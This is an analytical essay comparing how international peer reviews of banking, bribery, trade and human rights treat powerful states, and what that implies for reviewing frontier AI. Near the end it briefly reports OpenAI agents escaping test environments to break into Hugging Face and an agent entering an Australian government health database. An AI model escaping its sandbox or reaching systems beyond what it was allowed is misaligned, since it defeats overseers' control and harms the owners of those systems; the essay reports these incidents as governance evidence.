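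Here *b* measures how much harder every state fights for a pivotal grade, and *c* measures any general advantage that powerful states have in arguing for higher grades. The number of interest is *d*, the extra advantage that powerful states gain when a penalty is at stake. Suppose assessors raise 10 percent of ordinary grades for both kinds of state, 20 percent of pivotal grades for weak states and 40 percent of pivotal grades for powerful ones. Then *b* is 10 percentage points, *c* is zero and *d* is 20 percentage points.

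A powerful state might still earn those upgrades, because it can assign its best lawyers to the grades that matter and submit better evidence. The last step would be to remove names from the complete evidence for each disputed grade and give it to experts who do not know which grades were pivotal. The evidence justified the upgrades only if these experts also raise the powerful states' grades above those in the first draft. Hiding a country's identity would be difficult for laws and almost impossible for famous prosecutions, so the method would work best on technical compliance, where the assessors had the least discretion.

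## Cases where powerful states were marked down, reviewed more often or refused review

Powerful states sometimes do badly in peer review. In 2014 the European Union got the worst overall grade that bank regulators had yet given any jurisdiction for its capital rules. A few years earlier, other governments publicly criticised Britain over a bribery case. The IMF and the WTO review large economies more often than small ones. How strongly these cases count as evidence against favouritism depends on whether the judgement was harsh, whether a penalty followed, and whether the state changed.

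### The European Union's bank rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and regulators from 27 countries and territories. Its Basel III standards, agreed in 2010, set the minimum capital that banks must hold to absorb losses, and members check one another's laws against them. In December 2014, the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the third-highest of four grades. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, published the same day, rated the United States "largely compliant", the second-highest grade. Every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had received the top grade, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) lists Singapore,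 China and Brazil among them. The EU and the United States were home to 22 of the world's 30 most important banking groups.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) gives the full findings. A Canadian regulator led the team, with six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. None came from the EU, although nine of the Committee's 27 members were EU states. The team graded 14 parts of the EU's rules and found eight compliant and four largely compliant. The other two had serious gaps:

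- **Derivatives.** A bank can lose money on a derivative if the other party merely becomes more likely to default. Basel III requires capital against this risk, but EU law exempted trades with several kinds of customer. The team rated this part non-compliant.
- **Banks' own risk models.** EU law let banks that used their own models leave some loans, including loans to governments, out of them permanently. It also cut the capital needed for loans to small firms by about 24 percent. The team rated this part materially non-compliant.

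Two failures out of 14 were enough for a poor overall grade because the assessors considered each gap's importance, including its effect on banks' capital ratios. They also gave no credit for areas where EU law was stricter than Basel III. The FATF's referral thresholds depend only on the number of failures, so a country with a few serious gaps and good marks elsewhere, like the United States, would probably do worse under the Basel method.

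The EU praised the team's rigour but disputed some findings, such as those on mortgages and insurance subsidiaries. It accepted that the derivatives exemption departed from Basel III. However, the Committee had decided in September 2014 to rewrite that part of the standard, and the EU argued that it made little sense to change its law before seeing the new version.

The Committee finished the new standard in 2017 and softened it in 2020. The EU kept its exemption anyway, in 2019 and again in the 2024 law that introduced the last Basel III reforms, although the 2024 law made banks report how much capital the exempted trades would have required. In 2019 the EU also extended the discount for small firms to bigger loans. The EU received a harsh grade but no penalty, and it did not comply on the two main points.

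The other countries may have earned top grades because many of them amended their rules in response to the assessments. Such changes are easier for a regulator that can rewrite its own rules than for the EU, where they need agreement between governments and the European Parliament. The assessments also cover only written rules, not how strictly supervisors apply them. The grades are therefore good evidence that the assessors were willing to mark down powerful members, but weaker evidence that those members had the least safe banks.

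### Britain, the United States and foreign bribery

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. The convention requires its parties, now 46 according to Transparency International, to prosecute people and companies that bribe foreign officials. The parties review one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. A country under review can argue over its report but cannot block it.

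In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into payments by the arms company BAE Systems in connection with sales to Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Under Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, neither national economic interest nor relations with another state may influence such cases. Britain said it had acted to protect national security, which Article 5 does not mention, and in 2008 its highest court ruled that the decision was lawful.

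The Working Group expressed serious concern in January 2007 and decided in March to carry out an extra review. In its October 2008 report, it severely criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery law despite years of recommendations. It also warned that further delay could lead business partners and development banks to check British companies more carefully. The warning was not a formal penalty, but such checks could be costly for exporters.

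Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. The act created a specific offence of bribing a foreign official and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery. It is hard to tell how much the Working Group influenced the act, because the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had its own bribery project and published its proposals a month after the report. Pressure from abroad probably made the law harder to delay, but it did not lead Britain to reopen the Saudi investigation, whose closure had caused the dispute.

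The Working Group faced a similar problem with the United States on 10 February 2025, when President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against foreign bribery. The order barred new investigations and enforcement actions unless the attorney general approved them, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. The order's stated purpose, in its title, was American "economic and national security", so it conflicted with Article 5 more openly than the British decision had.

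The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows that the Group heard an oral update from the United States at its March meeting. Other members expressed concern, and the Group asked for another report in June. The Group was firmer with several smaller countries at the same meeting. It agreed to send letters to ministers in Norway and Spain, and to invite Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting because Denmark had been late with its reports. It had also held high-level missions to Peru and Slovenia earlier that year.

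Timing may explain what looks like favour towards the United States. The American order was only a month old, whereas the Group was following up older recommendations to Norway and Spain. Britain, too, had received only an expression of concern in the first month. A fairer test would be whether the Group would have ordered an extra review if the pause had continued.

The US Justice Department ended the brief pause on 10 June with new guidelines, which the National Law Review (2025) criticised for putting foreign targets ahead of American ones. The first indictment after the pause, unsealed in August, charged two Mexican nationals (Miller & Chevalier, *FCPA Autumn Review 2025*, 2025), but one case does not establish a pattern. There is also no good evidence that the Working Group caused the pause to end, since the order had presented the pause as temporary from the start.

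Prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland set up an anti-bribery taskforce on 20 March. One of them denied that it was a reaction to the American pause, but Mondaq's *US halt on foreign anti corruption enforcement prompts new European taskforce* took the absence of the United States as a sign that it was.

### Reviews that single out large economies

The IMF and the WTO both have written rules that direct more attention to large economies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a country could decline the IMF's in-depth review of its financial system, the Financial Sector Assessment Program. The United States did not complete its first review until 2010. In September of that year, the IMF's Executive Board required 25 jurisdictions to undergo the core of the review every five years. It chose them by the size of their financial sectors and how closely those sectors were linked to other countries'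 financial sectors, so the list included the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Britain.

The IMF's Board raised the number of members subject to compulsory review to 29 in 2013 and to 47 in 2021. Thirty-two of these must now be reviewed every five years and the other 15 every ten. Review is still voluntary for the rest.

Under the rule, large states could no longer avoid the review by not asking for one. But IMF staff, not peers, carry out the review, and it leads to advice rather than an overall grade or a penalty. The United States went through further assessments in 2015 and 2020. The rule clearly changed who has to undergo review, but it is much less clear that it changed how large states regulate their banks.

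The WTO reviews the trade policies of its largest traders most often, but it lengthened all the intervals in 2019:

| Members | Interval before 2019 | Interval since 2019 | Fall in the number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest traders | 2 years | 3 years | 33% |
| Next 16 | 4 years | 5 years | 20% |
| Others | 6 years | 7 years | 14% |

The least developed members may have longer intervals between reviews. Adding one year to every interval gave the most relief to the largest traders, which used to face three times as many reviews as an ordinary member and now face about 2.3 times as many.

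For each review, the WTO's secretariat and the government under review write separate reports, which the other members then discuss. The reviews give no grade, and under the WTO's founding agreement they are not meant for enforcing obligations or settling disputes. This may be why large traders accept frequent reviews. The system is good evidence that more important traders get more scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether members would be equally strict if more depended on the result.

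### Israel's absence from its human rights review

The Universal Periodic Review, the UN's human rights review of all 193 members, follows a fixed timetable, but governments can still stay away. Only Israel and the United States have missed their own turn.

Israel broke off relations with the UN Human Rights Council, which runs the reviews, in March 2012. JTA reported that the Council had just appointed a mission to investigate Israeli settlements. When Israel missed its review on 29 January 2013, the Council adopted a decision without a vote, according to *Non-cooperation of a State under review with the Universal Periodic Review Mechanism* (UN Human Rights Council, 2013). The revised draft, *The non-cooperation of a State under Review with the Universal Periodic Review* (UN Human Rights Council, 2013), expressed regret, moved the review to the autumn and told the Council's president to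 urge Israel to return. It also required the Council to consider further steps by its June session and made this approach a precedent for similar cases.

The president of the UN Human Rights Council wrote to Israel's ambassador in February and May 2013. On 3 June the ambassador replied that he wanted a diplomatic solution, according to the council's *Report of the President of the Human Rights Council* (2013). Israel attended its review nine months late, on 29 October, as DW's *Israel returns to UN Council* (2013) reported.

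Israel ended its boycott after bargaining with friendly governments, and the Council imposed no penalty. According to JTA, Western governments agreed in return to stay out of a standing Council debate on Israel's treatment of Palestinians and to work for Israel's admission to their regional group. Israel joined that group in Geneva in January 2014. The Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Israel admitted into WEOG at HRC 29 Nov 2013* (2013) described Israel as having been the only UN member without a regional group. Critics could call these concessions a reward for the boycott, but if the ministry's description was right, the admission also ended an inequality.

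### The United States stays away twice

The United States took part in its 2020 review although it was no longer a Council member, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Deafening Silence*. In 2025 it submitted no national report and missed its review on 7 November. The Council responded the same day with a decision that closely followed the one on Israel. In the passages quoted by Raja (2025) in *UN*, the Council expressed regret, called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked its president to keep reporting on his efforts, and moved the review to 2026. Raja mentions no deadline for considering further steps, which the decision on Israel had included. The decision on the United States carried no direct consequences, according to Weekly Echo's *US Refuses To Take Part In UN Review*.

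An automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting shows how members reached the decision. China said the text was too weak because it did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report. Cuba accepted the text on the understanding that it followed the 2013 precedent. The EU mildly regretted the country's absence. The president asked whether anyone wanted a vote, and nobody did.

The Council, unlike the FATF Plenary, can decide by majority. The United States had no seat from which to object, and no small group could have blocked a stronger text. Members who wanted one could have proposed it, even at the risk of losing the vote. The members therefore chose the mild response, though the precedent made that choice easy.

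On 10 November 2026 the United States became the first country to miss its review twice. A State Department spokesperson accused the Council of anti-American rhetoric and of failing to condemn the worst abusers, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026). The Council says it cannot hold a review without the country concerned. NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) reported that the Council has put off discussing how to respond until early 2027.

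Campaigners want the UN Human Rights Council to respond more firmly to the United States skipping its review. *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), by the Geneva-based human rights group ISHR, called for tighter scrutiny of the country. Other groups want the Council to hold the review anyway. Much of the material for it already exists, since UN bodies and campaign groups have submitted evidence and other governments have prepared questions.

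UN insiders told NPR that this could set a risky precedent. Even North Korea attends its reviews, and if the Council can review a country in its absence, other governments may decide that they need not come either. That risk is real, but doing nothing carries a similar one, because a government that sees the United States miss two reviews without any consequence learns that attendance is optional.

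The Council has also been patient with a weaker state, so power does not fully explain its patience. Nicaragua attended its review but then stopped cooperating and skipped the adoption of the final report. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026). It seems to lack the means or the will to penalise any absent state. Power may matter more when a government decides whether to attend. A poor country that depends on aid has more to fear from offending the other members than the United States does.

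### What made some reviews strict

| Case | Was the judgement harsh? | Did a penalty follow? | Did the state change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank rules, 2014 | Yes, the worst overall grade so far | No | Not on the two main points |
| Britain and BAE Systems, 2006–2010 | Yes, in a public report | No, only an extra review and a warning | It passed a new law but did not reopen the case |
| US bribery law, 2025 | Members expressed concern | No | It ended the pause, probably for its own reasons |
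| IMF compulsory assessments, since 2010 | No overall grade | No | Large states now undergo the review regularly |
| WTO trade reviews | No grade | No | Unclear |
| Israel's absence, 2013 | The Council expressed regret | No | It returned, with concessions |
| US absence, 2025 and 2026 | The Council expressed regret in 2025 | None so far | No |

A narrow technical standard probably helps reviewers to be strict. The Basel assessors compared one legal text with another, which left the EU fewer grounds for dispute than a government has when diplomats criticise its whole human rights record. But reviewers can be strict without such a standard. The FATF gave the United States low grades for its practical results on ownership, and assessing results takes much more judgement.

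Using professional assessors may also make reviews of powerful states stricter, since they have reputations among colleagues to protect. The Basel and FATF teams consisted of specialists, while diplomats speak for their governments in the human rights review. The British case shows that government representatives can also be harsh, at least when the state under review cannot block the report.

Fixed selection rules ensure that a powerful state is scheduled for review, but not that it takes part. The United States twice had fixed dates in Geneva and ignored both.

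Commercial rivalry may better explain the two harshest judgements. If European banks can hold less capital, or British companies can pay bribes without fear of prosecution, their competitors in other countries lose business. The governments reviewing the EU and Britain therefore have a selfish reason to be strict. They rarely have one in human rights reviews, where the victims are usually the reviewed state's own residents. The same motive could make reviewers too harsh, and the EU did dispute some of the Basel team's readings. But it accepted the largest finding, which suggests that the problem was real.

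None of the harsh judgements led to a formal penalty. This fits Randall Stone's prediction that powerful states save their influence for high-stakes decisions. But the lack of penalties does not prove that the reviewers were lenient, because the Basel Committee had no blacklist for small members either. Penalties can be unequal only in bodies that impose them, such as the FATF and the Kimberley Process.

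The Basel and British cases do not look like rare exceptions, since the FATF also gave the United States and China low grades. It is harder to tell how common such harsh judgements are, because these reviews are well known partly because a powerful state did badly, just as the Kimberley cases are well known because of disputes. The Basel programme is least affected by this problem, since it set out to assess every member on the same scale, and the most powerful jurisdictions did worst.

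## What the record implies for AI obligations aimed at leading AI states

The Basel assessors could mark the European Union down because it had agreed to a detailed standard and let outsiders check its laws against that standard. Governments have no comparable standard for AI. Any such standard would have to bind the United States and China above all, because they host most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The United States opposes any global system of control. China supports global rules, but on terms that could let it refuse inspectors.

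### Where governments stood in late 2026

At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted the framework to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

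The UN has a forum for discussing AI obligations but no negotiations on them. GDN Online reported that the forum's first meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held in Geneva in July, was not meant to produce a treaty. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never before discussed AI at any international meeting.

France chose a smaller group. On 9 November, nine companies signed the Paris Call along with the governments of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text in full. Two weeks later President Macron put the number of national leaders at 18. The United States and China were not among the original signatories, and neither is known to have joined since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the declaration covers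 some leading American developers without covering their government.

In the declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so each government still judges its own developers and no government reviews another. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

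The United States opposes global governance of AI. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure", Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He also rejected any "globalist" system for controlling the technology and wanted countries to write their own rules, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. He had taken the same position at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At home, a group of AI executives whom President Trump brought together in September signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls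 for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported.

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan, which objected to "burdensome regulations" and to growing Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration would rather set standards in practice by having other countries adopt American technology. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working with allies on particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

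China's position is less clear. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should soon form a global framework with broad agreement. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that in November he called the UN the main channel for governing technology and opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But a government could support such a framework and still refuse foreign assessors by calling their visit interference. In Xinhua's accounts of the two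 speeches, Fu did not offer to open Chinese developers to outside review.

Russia wants each state to decide its own AI controls and wants international dialogue to run by consensus, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The Kimberley Process also runs by consensus, which lets Russia keep its diamonds off the agenda.

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow measure. After their leaders met in September, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit both countries to talks but don't require either to let anyone check what it is doing.

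### The assessment that exists already

UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, runs the closest equivalent to a country review for AI. Its members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and a government can request a readiness assessment. National experts work with UNESCO to complete a long questionnaire on the country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, then publish a report with recommendations. Countries do not pass or fail, and they face no consequences for ignoring the report.

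Chile was the first country to complete an assessment, and Mexico, Morocco and Indonesia have also done so. The United States and China are not known to have completed one. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

One would expect this pattern from a voluntary review that offers advice. The review gives free expertise, and perhaps some goodwill from donors, to governments still building their AI policy, but it offers little new to those with their own testing institutes. The absence of the leading states is therefore weak evidence that they are hiding something. But it means the only established country assessment for AI has mostly examined states where no one is building a frontier model.

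### Proposals that borrow from existing reviews

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a much stronger system, called jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would create an international AI organisation to certify countries, not companies or models. It would work in roughly this order:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for how a state must regulate AI.
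2. Each state writes these into its law and licenses or supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's oversight meets the standards.
4. Other states ban imports of goods made with AI anywhere in their supply chain if they come from an uncertified country, and can also stop exporting specialised chips to it.

Applying the trade rules could be a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would then risk its own certificate, so governments would have a reason to enforce the bans even when they would rather not. The proposal borrows from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

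Certifying countries spares the organisation from inspecting every laboratory, and it suits governments that want to keep control of their own companies. But a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation's knowledge of what the national regulator does. For example, the United States kept a good FATF grade on its ownership rules for more than a year and a half after it had exempted its own companies from them.

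By 2025 some researchers had turned from certifying regulators to checking the computing directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, 2025) examined how states that distrust one another could check compliance with an AI agreement without exposing their secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips. The two states that most need checking would lead the coalition, which makes their participation more plausible but also gives them control over the rules.

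The proposals of 2026 are looser, and most would examine models instead of governments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and a way to verify what models can do, according to Borenstein and Peltz. Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Macron came closest to Trager's design when he argued that companies and countries should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access, though allAfrica gives no detail on who would check compliance.

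Testing models directly would avoid some of the favouritism in grading states, because whether a model helps a tester design a weapon doesn't depend on which country it comes from. But a government still has to give the testers access, and some government has to act on a bad result.

### An invented agreement

Suppose 40 states agree on 20 obligations for regulating frontier AI. Of the world's ten frontier developers, five are in one member state, Garrow, and four are in another, Hallin. Experts from other members grade each state pass or fail on every obligation. A state that fails eight obligations enters a process that can end in public listing. That proportion is close to the FATF's threshold of 15 out of 40. Three objections can block a listing.

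Garrow passes 19 obligations. It has a skilled regulator, its developers report incidents and its law protects whistleblowers. But the government has no legal power to stop a developer from using a model that has failed a safety test. Jessam, a poor country with no frontier developer, has never set up an AI regulator. It therefore fails eight obligations and goes into the listing process, which Garrow avoids.

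Some made-up numbers show how badly this misses the danger. Say that each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of building a model that ought to be stopped, and that a government with the power to stop such models catches 90 percent of them:

dangerous models in use per year = developers × chance of building one × share not stopped

If Garrow had the missing power, its expected number would be 5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year, or one per century. Without the power, the expected number is 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.1 per year, or one per decade, so failing a single obligation has made Garrow ten times as dangerous. Jessam has no developers, so its expected number is zero whatever its grades.

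Leniency could also enter at each of the four stages.

**Selection.** Garrow and Hallin would probably come first on any list ordered by risk, so it would be easier for them to escape through the scope of the review than to avoid being selected. If the review covers only models that developers sell, Garrow's companies could run their most capable model internally for a year before any assessor had a right to ask about it. The Paris Call partly addresses this, since its signatories promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use.

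Without Garrow and Hallin, the agreement would cover one developer in ten. Both can therefore demand weaker rules as a condition of joining, and Randall Stone's theory of outside options predicts that they would. A threshold of eight failures would in effect exempt them without naming them, because neither is ever likely to fail eight.

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them work in Garrow or Hallin. A team that excludes Garrow's nationals will rely on Hallin's, who may grade Garrow harshly to embarrass a rival, or leniently because Garrow's experts will review Hallin next year. In the FATF, a government rarely knows which country's experts will assess it next, but Garrow and Hallin would.

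Suppose someone nominates Garrow for listing despite its grades. If each of the other 39 members had a 1 percent chance of objecting, the listing would pass 99 percent of the time. But if 12 of them run their hospitals and tax offices on models from Garrow, and each of those 12 has a 20 percent chance of objecting, the listing would pass 48 percent of the time. If Hallin also has the same gap in its law and is certain to object for fear of being next, the figure falls to 23 percent.

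Jessam has no customers to object on its behalf, but Zimbabwe's experience in the diamond scheme suggests that it could still be safe if it had three loyal neighbours.

### Six ways to design a stricter review

Each of these design choices has a precedent in another field, though some of the precedents are only partial.

| Design choice | Closest precedent | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers | FATF thresholds for referral | Malta was referred with the minimum number of poor grades, while the United States stayed out despite its ownership gap |
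| Referral for a single critical failure | The Basel Committee's weighing of gaps by importance | Two serious gaps out of 14 gave the EU the worst grade so far, but no penalty |
| Mandatory review of the leading states | IMF assessments of large financial sectors | Large financial centres now undergo them regularly |
| Decisions that a few members cannot block | The UN Human Rights Council, which can vote | It still responded mildly when the United States stayed away |
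| Assessors not chosen by governments | IMF staff | An IMF-led team graded China harshly in 2019, but IMF staff had missed the risks in American finance before 2008 |
| Market penalties | The EU's high-risk list and the G7's diamond ban | Western governments used both against Russia after consensus bodies would not act |

Fixed triggers make it harder to quietly exempt a state after reviewers have graded it. The main objection is that they go out of date, which is a bigger problem for AI because it changes much faster than banking law. A trigger based on the computing power used to train a model, for example, would miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous after its developer improves it in other ways. Members could revise the triggers every year, but each revision would give the leading states another chance to weaken them.

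Referral for a single critical failure is the change that would catch Garrow. FATF members rejected a version of it, and the main objection is still that a state would fight very hard over a grade that could get it listed. The agreement could limit such fights by reserving automatic referral for questions with a factual answer. For example, lawyers can read the statute to settle whether Garrow's regulator has the legal power to stop a model. They can't settle that way whether the regulator would dare to use the power, so a state could pass the test with a law it never intends to apply.

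Mandatory review has worked well at the IMF, but the IMF gives states advice and no overall grade. The objection to mandatory review is that a state can be scheduled for review and still not attend, as the American absences from the UN human rights review showed. An AI review is even easier to obstruct because most of the evidence on a frontier model is inside the company. Much of the evidence on human rights is public, so campaigners can supply it when a government stays away.

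Voting would make a large difference on paper. If Garrow's listing needed the support of two-thirds of the other 39 members, it would take 14 votes to block it. The listing would pass almost every time, even if Hallin voted against it and each of the 12 dependent members had a 50 percent chance of doing the same. But an outvoted Garrow can ignore the result or leave. Voting also does not make members willing to act, as the Human Rights Council's mild response to the United States showed.

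Independent assessors would reduce the bargaining between Garrow and Hallin, and the UN has made a start. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI published an account in September of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel was not grading the United States, but it was willing to describe a serious failure at an American company in public. The main objection is that assessors depend on developers for access and often for their careers. An expert who hopes to work at one of Garrow's companies has a reason to be lenient even without any bargaining between governments.

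Market penalties have the strongest theoretical case, because they do not need the leading states' consent. American policy gives buyers some leverage, since the administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and would lose influence if they refused. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested a modest version, which would make the buying government's ability to cut off an AI service in an emergency "a condition of the sale". A small state could write this into a contract without waiting for a treaty.

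The penalty may hurt the buyer more than the seller. A country that bans Garrow's models has to run its hospitals on different models, which may come from Hallin. Each buyer would prefer that other buyers enforce the ban. Trager's rule that a certified country must apply the trade restrictions is meant to prevent this, but it would be hard to enforce against a dozen dependent economies at once. China would also resist, since Fu has criticised technological barriers and the pressure on states to choose sides.

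The six choices depend on one another. Mandatory review by independent assessors would still leave Garrow with 19 passes out of 20 and no referral. If a single critical failure triggered referral, Garrow would be referred, but three customers could then block the listing. Of the six choices, single-failure referral and voting would change Garrow's result the most, and a leading state has the most reason to reject those two.

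### Whether strict review would drive the leading states out

Critics of strict review can argue that Garrow and Hallin won't join if they expect a humiliating grade or a trade ban, and that a weak agreement covering all ten developers is better than a strong one covering only one. Supporters can reply that a review with no consequences certifies little, and may even do harm if buyers treat the certificate as proof of safety.

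The choice depends on how likely the leading states are to leave and how much a mild review achieves. Suppose that strict review would cut the risk from frontier AI by 50 percent and mild review by 10 percent, that the leading states always accept mild review, and that nothing is gained if they leave. If *q* is the chance that strict review drives them out, it is still the better bet when:

(1 − q) × 50 > 10

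That holds as long as *q* is below 80 percent, which looks like a generous margin. But there are two leading states, and neither is likely to accept limits that the other has escaped. If the departure of either one ends the agreement, and each leaves independently with probability *x*, the condition becomes:

(1 − x)² × 50 > 10

Now *x* has to be below about 55 percent, and the chance that the United States would refuse a strict review today is probably higher, given what Kratsios told the Security Council.

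If mild review instead raised the risk by 5 percent, because buyers saw the certificate and dropped their own checks, strict review would be better however likely the leading states were to leave. Even having no agreement would be safer than having a misleading one. How much buyers would relax their checks is a guess, but governments do write such ratings into their own rules for firms, as they have with the FATF's lists.

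Existing reviews give the critics less support than they might expect. The United States has stayed in the FATF through repeated low grades for ownership transparency, the EU stayed in the Basel Committee after its poor grade, and Russia still pays its FATF dues while suspended. But none of them faced a listing or a trade penalty from the body concerned, so these cases show only that powerful states will tolerate harsh grades. The American absences from the human rights review do support the critics, and that review gives no grades.

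A reasonable compromise would be to insist on candid, published grades and negotiate over the penalties. Buyers and insurers can act on a bad grade by themselves, much as the EU acted alone on Russia. The risk is that the penalties are never imposed. The EU, for example, still had its derivatives exemption ten years after its poor grade.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Existing peer reviews cover many states. The FATF's network has more than 200 jurisdictions, so assessors can compare a country with dozens of others, and researchers can at least try to measure bias. With only two leading AI states, nobody could tell whether a difference in their grades reflected favour or merit. Most of the other members would not really be their peers, because they would have no frontier developers of their own and little experience of regulating one.

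But bystander countries exposed to AI incidents may have a strong selfish reason to be strict with the states that host the developers, as commercial rivals did when they judged the EU's bank rules and Britain's bribery law. On the day of the September Security Council meeting, for example, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

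Secrecy is a harder problem. FATF assessors mostly read laws, statistics and case files, which a government can share without revealing much sensitive information. An AI assessor may need to see how a company trains its models, or to test one before release, and leaked details could be worth billions to a competitor. Garrow would be reckless to admit an expert from Hallin, but if it admits only experts it trusts, the review loses much of its independence.

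Cheating would also leave fewer traces. The mission to Zimbabwe could detect smuggling in the trade statistics because smuggled diamonds leave a gap somewhere, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no inventory would show a loss. Assessors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but this shows only how much computing took place, not what it was for. This is why so much of the work in the 2025 proposals went into new ways of checking how chips are used. Until such methods work reliably, assessors would have to take much of what developers tell them on trust.

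Military value may be the most important difference. A government that closes its anonymous companies to criminals loses some fees and gains better policing, but one that holds back its most capable models may believe it is giving an enemy an advantage, and no bad grade outweighs that. Guterres has warned that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring, and that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a few companies. Trager's proposal understandably covers only civilian AI, but the same model can be used to write a company's software and to look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. Exempting military use could therefore remove the most dangerous work from review, while without that exemption the two states would have to show each other part of their arsenals.
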